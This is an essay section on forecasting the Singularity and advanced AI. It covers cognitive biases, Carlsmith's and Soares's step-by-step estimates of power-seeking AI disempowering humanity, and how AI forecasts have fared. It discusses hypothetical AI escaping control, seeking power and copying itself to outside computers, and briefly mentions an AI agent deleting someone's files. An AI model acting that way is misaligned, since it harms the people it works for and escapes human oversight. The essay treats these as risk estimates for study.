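One famous book has led many people to assume that believers will never do this. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. Early that morning, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity then began seeking converts, because winning others over eased the discomfort of having been wrong, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance.

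If *When Prophecy Fails* were right, a missed date for the Singularity might make believers more fervent. But Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. (This is Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, not the technology writer.) Martin's group had been seeking converts for months before the predicted flood. Her follower Charles Laughead had sent letters to editors, at least one magazine had printed them, and the group was planning a book. After the flood did not come, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up.

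One of Kelly's examples comes from the book itself. In early December, a salesman of cemetery plots came to the door, and Martin and a follower explained the prophecy to him for over an hour. On 18 December, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The psychologists counted the conversation with the salesman as part of a period with little recruiting, and the lecture to the sergeant as evidence of new zeal.

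The psychologists also influenced what they had come to observe. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failed prophecy, he told Laughead that he was losing his faith, and Laughead answered with a passionate speech about why he could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that explained the failure.

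Not everyone accepts that Kelly's findings overturn decades of research, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025). Laboratory experiments also support dissonance theory, and Kelly's findings do not affect that evidence. But later studies of failed prophecies are consistent with his findings. He cites research on a Pentecostal group that did not start recruiting after its predicted date passed, a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses, who recruited less.

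Some religious movements, such as the Witnesses, survive after their predicted dates prove wrong. Kelly warns that surviving movements are easier to study than those that fell apart, which makes survival look more common than it is. Nobody can tell from Martin's group what believers in the Singularity will do if it hasn't happened by the end of 2045. One has to look at how each believer treats evidence.

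### Telling a faith from a forecast

Aaronson's standard suggests three questions for anyone who expects a Singularity, whether with hope or dread. Can they name an observation that would change their mind? When they change a predicted date, do they say so and explain why? Do they think human choices will decide the outcome?

The question about human choices matters in practice. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a study of how beliefs about the end of the world affect people's responses to threats including AI. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who believed divine forces control the end were less likely to support preventing it. But a belief in human choice can still be religious. The prophet Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall, but God spared the city because its people repented. Mascareño (2024),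 in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, finds that stories about AI and climate change also present catastrophe as inevitable yet avoidable if people act now.

Singularity Utopia wrote for a campaign called Singularity-2045, which does poorly on these questions. On the first of every month, at 20:45 or earlier, supporters were to send friends or strangers messages such as "Nanobot revolution, AI aware, technological utopia". The campaign forecast that the Singularity would arrive no later than 2045, but it also treated the date as a goal, calling it "our deadline". Mixing the two makes the forecast hard to refute, because a missed deadline can always be blamed on supporters not trying hard enough. Singularity Utopia calls the idea "based wholly on science" but names no scientific result that would count against it. The campaign believed that people could bring the Singularity sooner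 by raising awareness, but not that they had to make any choices for it to turn out well.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, is a pessimistic example. In his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he warned that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology could threaten human life because their products might copy themselves, which guns and bombs can't do. Hughes classifies him under apocalypticism. Yet Joy clearly thought people could choose, because he asked scientists to voluntarily give up the most dangerous research.

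Joy does less well on evidence. He set no date for a catastrophe, so he never had one to revise, and 26 years without a catastrophe don't refute a warning about what might happen. If people who warn of extinction are right, nobody will be left to confirm it, so they have to name earlier signs instead. Joy could, for example, have predicted how easy it would be for an amateur to build a dangerous virus by 2010.

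One such sign came in 2005, when scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Joy and Kurzweil, the pessimist and the optimist, jointly condemned the publication as a recipe for a weapon. By a year later, a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine against the strain. The vaccine is evidence about how the benefits of openness compare with its risks, and a forecaster would have to take it into account. It doesn't prove that publishing was safe, since an attack could still come.

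## Why do forecasters distrust detailed stories about the future?

A person can expect the Singularity for secular reasons and still be far too sure how it will end. One cause is narrative certainty, which is confidence in a forecast because its story is coherent, rather than because there is evidence for each step. Psychologists have found that adding details to a prediction can make people think it more likely, even though each detail is another way for it to be wrong.

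### An invasion of Poland

The conjunction rule is the rule of probability that several events together are never more likely than any one of them alone. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens, so A and B together cannot be more likely than A alone. People often break this rule, as the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known problem, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The extra detail fits her description, so the statement sounds more plausible even though it is less likely to be true.

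Some people might take "bank teller" in that list to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To rule out such misreadings in their experiments on forecasting, Tversky and Kahneman showed each group only one version of a prediction. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. Two similar pairs of predictions gave the same pattern:

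| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

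Tversky and Kahneman thought that people confuse how likely two events are to happen together with how likely one is if the other happens. A diplomatic break would have been quite likely if the Soviet Union had invaded Poland, so people overestimate the chance of both, even though the invasion itself was unlikely. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They asked students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and a different man's age, which removed the link between age and illness, only 29% made the mistake.

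Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. The group with the shorter question may have done worse because nobody had reminded them of Poland. But if the reminder was useful, it should have raised the estimate for a diplomatic break by at least as much as the estimate for the break and the invasion together, so the two groups' averages cannot both be right.

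Predictions about the Singularity often specify a cause. Ray Kurzweil's age-reversing robots, for instance, make it easier to imagine people living for centuries. But people could live that long in many other ways, so the prediction that includes the robots must be less likely than the prediction of long life alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Conjunction Fallacy* makes the same point by asking readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to a prediction.

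### Ten likely steps

Tversky and Kahneman also warned against judging a plan by how smoothly one can imagine it going. People tend to overestimate a plan's chances because each step it requires is likely to succeed and each of the many ways it could fail seems unlikely.

Suppose, for example, that a nearly ideal world after the Singularity requires ten things:

1. AI systems become far more capable than people.
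2. Their aims suit people.
3. Nobody uses them to seize power or start a catastrophic war.
4. They make the discoveries that medicine needs.
5. Trials confirm that the treatments work.
6. Regulators approve the treatments.
7. Factories can make enough of them.
8. Poor people can get them.
9. People who lose their jobs keep an income.
10. People enjoy the lives that result.

Give each of these an 80% chance of happening once the ones before it have happened. Most people would call something with an 80% chance likely. The chance that all ten happen is

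0.8 × 0.8 × ... × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. If each step has a 90% chance, the total is still only 35%. To make the good world as likely as not, the steps would need an average chance of about 93%.

A storyteller can describe all ten steps plausibly in one paragraph, and a reader who accepts each step may not notice how much less likely the whole sequence is than any one of them.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and Canada

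Experts with a big theory are especially good at telling detailed stories about the future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over nearly two decades, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big idea, and foxes, who drew on many small ones. Hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", according to an essay in Cato Unbound.

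The foxes were better calibrated, meaning that when they called events 70% likely, closer to 70% of those events happened. They were also better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not.

One reason was that foxes changed their minds more when events surprised them. According to a summary of *Expert Political Judgment* on Jason Collins's blog, foxes adjusted their confidence by about 59% of the amount that the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. If two experts were both 80% sure of a theory, and an event should have reduced their confidence to 30%, the typical fox would drop to about 50% and the typical hedgehog to about 70%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after seeing evidence against their views.

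Kurzweil is a hedgehog by this standard, because he explains everything from the first cells to the personal computer by one law. So is anyone who concludes from the orthogonality thesis alone that ruin is certain. Their reliance on one big idea is a reason to trust their confidence less, although such forecasts are occasionally right.

Tetlock's experts were not forecasting new technology, and expertise may matter more on some subjects than on others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every topic. The researchers had chosen things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. The Singularity would be much harder to forecast, because almost everything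 would be changing at once.

A natural remedy for overconfidence is to imagine other ways things could go. Consultants sell businesses scenarios, which are detailed accounts of possible futures, for this purpose. Tetlock tested the method by having his experts imagine various ways Canada might break up or hold together, and the economist Bryan Caplan described the results in a post for Econlib (2006). The experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes should have totaled 100%, but they rose from about 100% before the exercise to 158% afterward.

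Picturing each outcome in detail had made it seem more likely to the experts. Dividing such estimates by 1.58 brings their total back to 100%, which lowers a 40% estimate to about 25%. The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for things that never happened. Foxes who specialized in the subject were misled the most, presumably because they could think of the most convincing details. Hedgehogs were misled less because they tended to scoff at strange possibilities.

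Someone who reads one vivid account of an AI utopia and one of an AI catastrophe may overestimate how likely both are. Reading more stories doesn't correct this unless the reader also lists every outcome, including the dull ones nobody writes about, and checks that the probabilities add up to 100%.

### Does wanting something make it seem likely?

The evidence that hope makes people expect what they want is weaker than many people assume. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) reported finding only 30 experiments that tested this directly, and they called the evidence "at best, mixed".

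Surveys show that sports fans and voters tend to expect their own side to win. But fans know more about their own team's strengths, and some voters come to like a candidate because they expect them to win. To test whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it, an experimenter has to change what people want without changing what they know.

The classic experiment uses a deck of cards, some of them marked. The experimenter tells people what share of the cards are marked, and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money. People then predict whether the next card will be marked. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money, and paying them to be accurate doesn't seem to reduce this effect. The effect is largest when half of the cards are marked, and it usually disappears if the experimenter asks for a probability instead of a yes or no.

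Krizan and Windschitl's explanation is that people are optimistic when they have to guess. They can see that the chance is 50% but have to answer, so they choose the answer they like. This also fits an experiment with trivia questions, in which a prize for one answer made no difference unless the question was so hard that both answers seemed equally good.

Later experiments came closer to everyday life. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues assigned students to a blue or a yellow team and raced pairs of toy cars down a sloping board. The students' predictions favored their own team's cars, especially when the two cars looked equally fast. Another paper, *Not by desire alone*, says that newer demonstrations have eased doubts about whether wishful thinking is real.

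A study in the *American Economic Review*, described by Neuroscience News, tested wishful thinking about bad outcomes as well as good ones. People were worse at recognizing a pattern when it meant that they might get an electric shock. If the same happens with AI, dread would make some people underestimate the danger, so one can't assume that those who predict catastrophe are simply frightened.

Nobody in these experiments could influence the outcome, whereas the head of an AI company can. But the findings suggest when hope is most likely to distort a forecast about the Singularity. The evidence on how it will end is thin and points both ways, as it did for the deck with half its cards marked, and a speaker on a stage usually has to say what *will* happen. The same speaker may give a much more sober answer if asked for a probability.

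### Liking a technology

People's general feelings about a technology also affect how they judge it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. People who like nuclear power, for example, tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it tend to do the reverse.

Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). They told students about only one side of a technology, for example that nuclear power had high benefits. Many then judged its risks to be lower, although they had been told nothing about the risks. In another experiment, students linked high benefits with low risks more strongly when they had to answer quickly and had less time to consider each separately.

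This is a particularly bad way to judge powerful AI, because its benefits and risks come from the same abilities. A system that can design a new drug without help could probably also design a poison. Learning that AI may cure most cancers should therefore, if anything, raise a reader's estimate of how much harm it could do. Likewise, a report of an AI agent deleting somebody's files is not evidence that AI will be bad at medical research.

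### Trump's six stages

The lesson of the ten steps can be taken too far. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each and put his overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

Unlikely things sometimes happen, so this alone doesn't show that Silver's forecast was bad. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives a better test. Once Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices show the odds, put it at 74%.

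Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple stage fallacy. Someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and gets a number that is much too low. The multiplication is correct, but the probabilities are often wrong. People forget that each one should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. For example, if Trump had won four stages against expectations, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and more likely to win the next. People also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. And they avoid numbers such as 95% because these sound overconfident, so every added stage lowers the final probability, and a motivated skeptic can make anything look improbable by adding more.

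Here is how much the first mistake could matter in the example of the ten steps. Suppose there is an even chance that the world will handle AI competently. If it does, each step has a 98% chance of going well, and if it doesn't, each has a 62% chance. Taken separately, each step still has an 80% chance, the average of the two. But the chance that all ten go well is now

½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

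or 41%, almost four times the earlier figure. If nine steps have gone well, the world is almost certainly a competent one, and the tenth has about a 97% chance. The 11% figure is right only if somebody who had watched nine successes in a row would still give the tenth just 80%.

The reference page *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that people who have just learned about the conjunction fallacy may be the easiest to mislead this way. Yudkowsky's worst example of the error was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, and that he knew of only one likely route to success. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. This seems reasonable, since a person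 who refuses to split a forecast into steps can easily overlook one.

### Multiplying the chances of doom

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe step by step is by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered whether AI systems would take control from humanity by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier ones were true:

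| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at reasonable cost, very capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
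| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith told readers to hold these numbers very lightly. When he tried lower and higher values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also sensed that his picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to over 10%. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, so a reader in 2026 might put the first two premises close to 100%, which would also bring the total to about 10%.

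Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain will drift toward 50% at every step. With six steps, their final estimate will be near 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and with three it will be near 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares found the same mistake in his own estimates, which came out at 77% when he used three steps and 69% when he used six.

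The number of steps explains little of the disagreement, though, which was mainly about AI itself. Carlsmith had included a version with three premises, which also gave about 5%, but he admitted that this was a limited check because he was used to thinking in terms of six. Soares used the same three premises to get his 77%. They gave fairly similar chances that the systems would exist by 2070, 65% for Carlsmith and 85% for Soares. But Carlsmith put the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build at 35%, and the chance that unsafe ones would then disempower humanity at 20%, while Soares put both at 95%.

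Soares also showed that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are careful and competent. Someone might give these chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, since even mediocre researchers could solve an easy problem. He added that some predictions do require many things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. One has to check which steps each particular argument requires.

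A year later, Soares made his positive case under the username So8res in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), putting the chance of ruin above 90%. He thought ruin was the default and could come about in many ways, whereas survival required a long list of things to go right, including companies being cautious, someone finding a technical solution and governments not getting in the way. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that AI has many advantages over people, such as speed, and that any one of them would be enough for AI to outperform people.

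Listing routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing stages can shrink it. If five independent routes to ruin each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But if all five require an AI with bad aims, and the chance of building one is 30%, the total cannot be more than 30%, however many such routes somebody adds to the list.

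Soares accepted that his items were connected, and that the chance of survival was therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He thought the main connection was how competently humanity acts, and the US government's response to COVID-19 had given him little hope that it would act competently. A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares had assumed, without listing it as a premise, that an early AI that turned against humanity would win. Every route to ruin in his argument therefore depended on this assumption.

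### Does utopia need more to go right?

A nearly ideal world, by definition, depends on more conditions than a catastrophe does. People have to be healthy, safe, free and reasonably content all at once, and a serious failure in any of these would spoil it. A catastrophe needs only one large enough disaster, such as an AI with bad aims, an engineered virus or a war between countries racing to build AI.

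This comparison is between a utopia and *any* catastrophe, but a particular catastrophe can need as many steps as a utopia. A prediction that one company's AI will escape, hide, build a weapon and kill everybody in 2030 has as many steps as Kurzweil's story and deserves the same skepticism.

Utopia is more likely than the ten-step calculation implies, for two reasons. First, people can often correct a failure on the way to a good world. If the gains from AI go to a few owners in 2040, voters might share them out in 2050, though nobody can correct extinction. Second, the steps are connected. A superintelligence that aimed to help people flourish could help with the medicine, the factories and the distribution. A hopeful forecast then depends less on ten independent successes than on the two premises with the least evidence, that AI systems will have good aims and that the people who control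 them will too.

The long odds against utopia don't make catastrophe likely. If utopia had an 11% chance and catastrophe a 10% chance, the other 79% would cover everything else, including worlds much better than the present one that still have crime, boredom and unfair taxes. It is easy to underestimate how likely these worlds are because few people write stories about them.

### Why write scenarios anyway?

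Tversky and Kahneman objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge probabilities, but they thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was possible. A scenario can also correct the tendency they described to overlook the many unlikely ways a plan can fail. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) assumes that the arrival of advanced AI has gone very badly and looks for different ways this could have happened. Working backward from a failure makes it harder to stop at the first coherent story.

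Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, argues that a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through it concretely even once. His example comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario he had just helped publish in which governments slow AI development. The plan lets computing power build up but keeps it away from research on more capable AI. Tom Davidson criticized this as "dry tinder", because developers could quickly switch the computers to that research if the rules broke down. This problem would be hard to notice if the plan were only that governments should slow AI development. Larsen wants many competing scenarios, some predicting what will happen and others recommending what to do.

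Details also let other people check a forecast, whereas a prediction that AI will "transform society" can never clearly fail. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, their month-by-month story of superhuman AI, partly because concrete predictions let readers find out years later who was right.

The same details make it almost certain that the story as a whole will be wrong. Suppose a scenario makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 70% chance of coming true. The chance that all 20 come true is less than one in a thousand, but about 14 of them should. A reader who rejects the scenario at the first mistake, or accepts it all after the first success, is judging it badly. It's better to count how many predictions came true and compare that number with how confident the writers were.

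*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) discusses a way to combine stories with probabilities. Planners write several very different scenarios, identify events in the next year or two that would be early signs of each, and ask forecasters how likely those events are. For AI, a hopeful scenario might include regulators approving a drug that an AI system designed, and a grim one might include an AI agent copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control. Forecasters can estimate the probability of each event and check their estimates without waiting until 2045.

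## How accurate have forecasts of advanced AI been?

Researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. Early predictors often expected it too soon. Since 2022, forecasters have also answered narrower questions about what AI will be able to do and when, and even people with excellent forecasting records have underestimated its progress.

### Ninety-five dates

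Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range. The dates often differed by fifty years, but about a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after making the prediction. A date that near makes a predictor's work seem important, yet nobody can call it wrong until late in the predictor's career.

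Armstrong and Sotala tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and these had placed AI about as many years ahead as the rest did. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions suffered from the same mistakes. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed. Someone who said in 2007 that human-level AI was 20 years away was predicting it for 2027, which no longer looks foolish.

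Their most striking finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a spreadsheet mistake. The column they had read as "is this person an expert?" seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil therefore each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

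| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the people trying to build human-level AI clearly expected it sooner than most. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests two reasons published forecasts tend to give early dates: optimists are more likely to enter the field, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. AI Impacts still considers such predictions potentially informative, though less reliable than many other kinds of prediction.

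Skeptics have a mixed record too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted that the high hopes of the first AI researchers would fade, partly because computers would struggle with the ambiguity of ordinary language. But he also suggested that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do.

### Kurzweil's report card

Kurzweil's record is unusually easy to check because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) makes detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale. They judged 42% to be true or weakly true and 46% to be false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A second group of volunteers was harsher, rating 30% true and 57% false.

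Kurzweil's own assessments gave him 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another, or 94% and 86%.

Some of this gap comes from how one counts. If three predictions depend on a fourth that turns out false, Kurzweil might count one miss where Armstrong counts four. The statements also differ in difficulty. Kurzweil predicted that long-distance roads would be "intelligent" and that local roads would mostly still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, but the second was not a bold prediction. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance because many of the statements were so specific, though he admitted that nobody could say what score chance would give.

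Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 were less accurate. Thirty-four volunteers rated 105 statements, and about half of their ratings were outright "false", while only a quarter were on the true side. He had expected, for example, phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. A commenter on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, such as speech recognition and translation. If so, his forecasts of AI itself are more credible than his promise of robots that reverse aging.

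### A gold medal at 2.3%

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, has run the most careful tests of AI forecasts. In the summer and autumn of 2022, it brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate probability forecasts in past tournaments. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading one another.

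By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored significantly higher than both groups had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Both groups had expected too much progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general.

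The biggest surprise came at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

This result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were careless. It is stronger evidence when combined with the tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, because all the errors were in the same direction. But the errors aren't independent, since most of them occurred because language models improved faster than people expected.

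### A Millennium problem by 2040

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. The institute collected these answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

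AI solved two of the problems in autumn 2026, Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved, because it needed insight, not just years of hard work.

The median expert was right that AI would probably do this by 2040, but it happened surprisingly early. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, the median forecast of 60% gives about 4% a year, and AI needed only one year. Many other AI researchers were further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who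 predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

LEAP's forecasts about programming went out of date even faster. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader urged caution, because 33% meant 5 of 15 problems. The earlier leading models had solved only one each, but three between them, so GPT-5.2 added just two to the number of problems AI had solved.

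### Time horizons

Test scores have a maximum, and models reach it quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no maximum, called the time horizon. It is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a programmer an hour has a 50% time horizon of one hour.

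For years this horizon doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. By early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the old rate and 100 hours at the new one, so a forecaster who assumes the wrong rate will soon be badly wrong. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 METR still put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

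LEAP's panelists forecast this measure in April and May 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

A time horizon is less useful for predicting when AI will replace programmers because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

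### How large an effect by 2040?

Respondents to the same LEAP survey also estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040. They used a scale from Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity is a technology of the century (level 8) and agriculture is a technology of the millennium (level 9). The rise of humans is level 10.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average put a 35% chance on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. Superforecasters' averages were almost the same, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Among people who had also answered the question nine months earlier, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, at about 7.2.

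The typical expert expects AI to matter about as much as electricity, and sees a roughly one in three chance that it will matter at least as much as farming. The median expert also gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as an affordable system that outperforms at least 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their occupations. If it comes, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

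The panelists' answers about 2040 and 2050 can't be scored yet. But in the same survey they forecast time horizons, and AI nearly met those forecasts within three weeks. This is some reason to suspect that their longer-range answers also put progress too late.

### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, makes far bolder predictions than LEAP's median expert. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025, after more than a dozen role-playing exercises about how events might unfold. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

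In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

Some individual results were far from this average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, but a simple average over all the predictions gives 75%.

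At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would still happen, but later. January 2027 is 21 months after the scenario came out, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, which moves that date to the end of 2027. December 2027 is 32 months after publication, and 32 ÷ 0.65 is about 49 months, which moves it to mid-2029. The period in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence would therefore start about a year late and last about a year and a half instead of a year.

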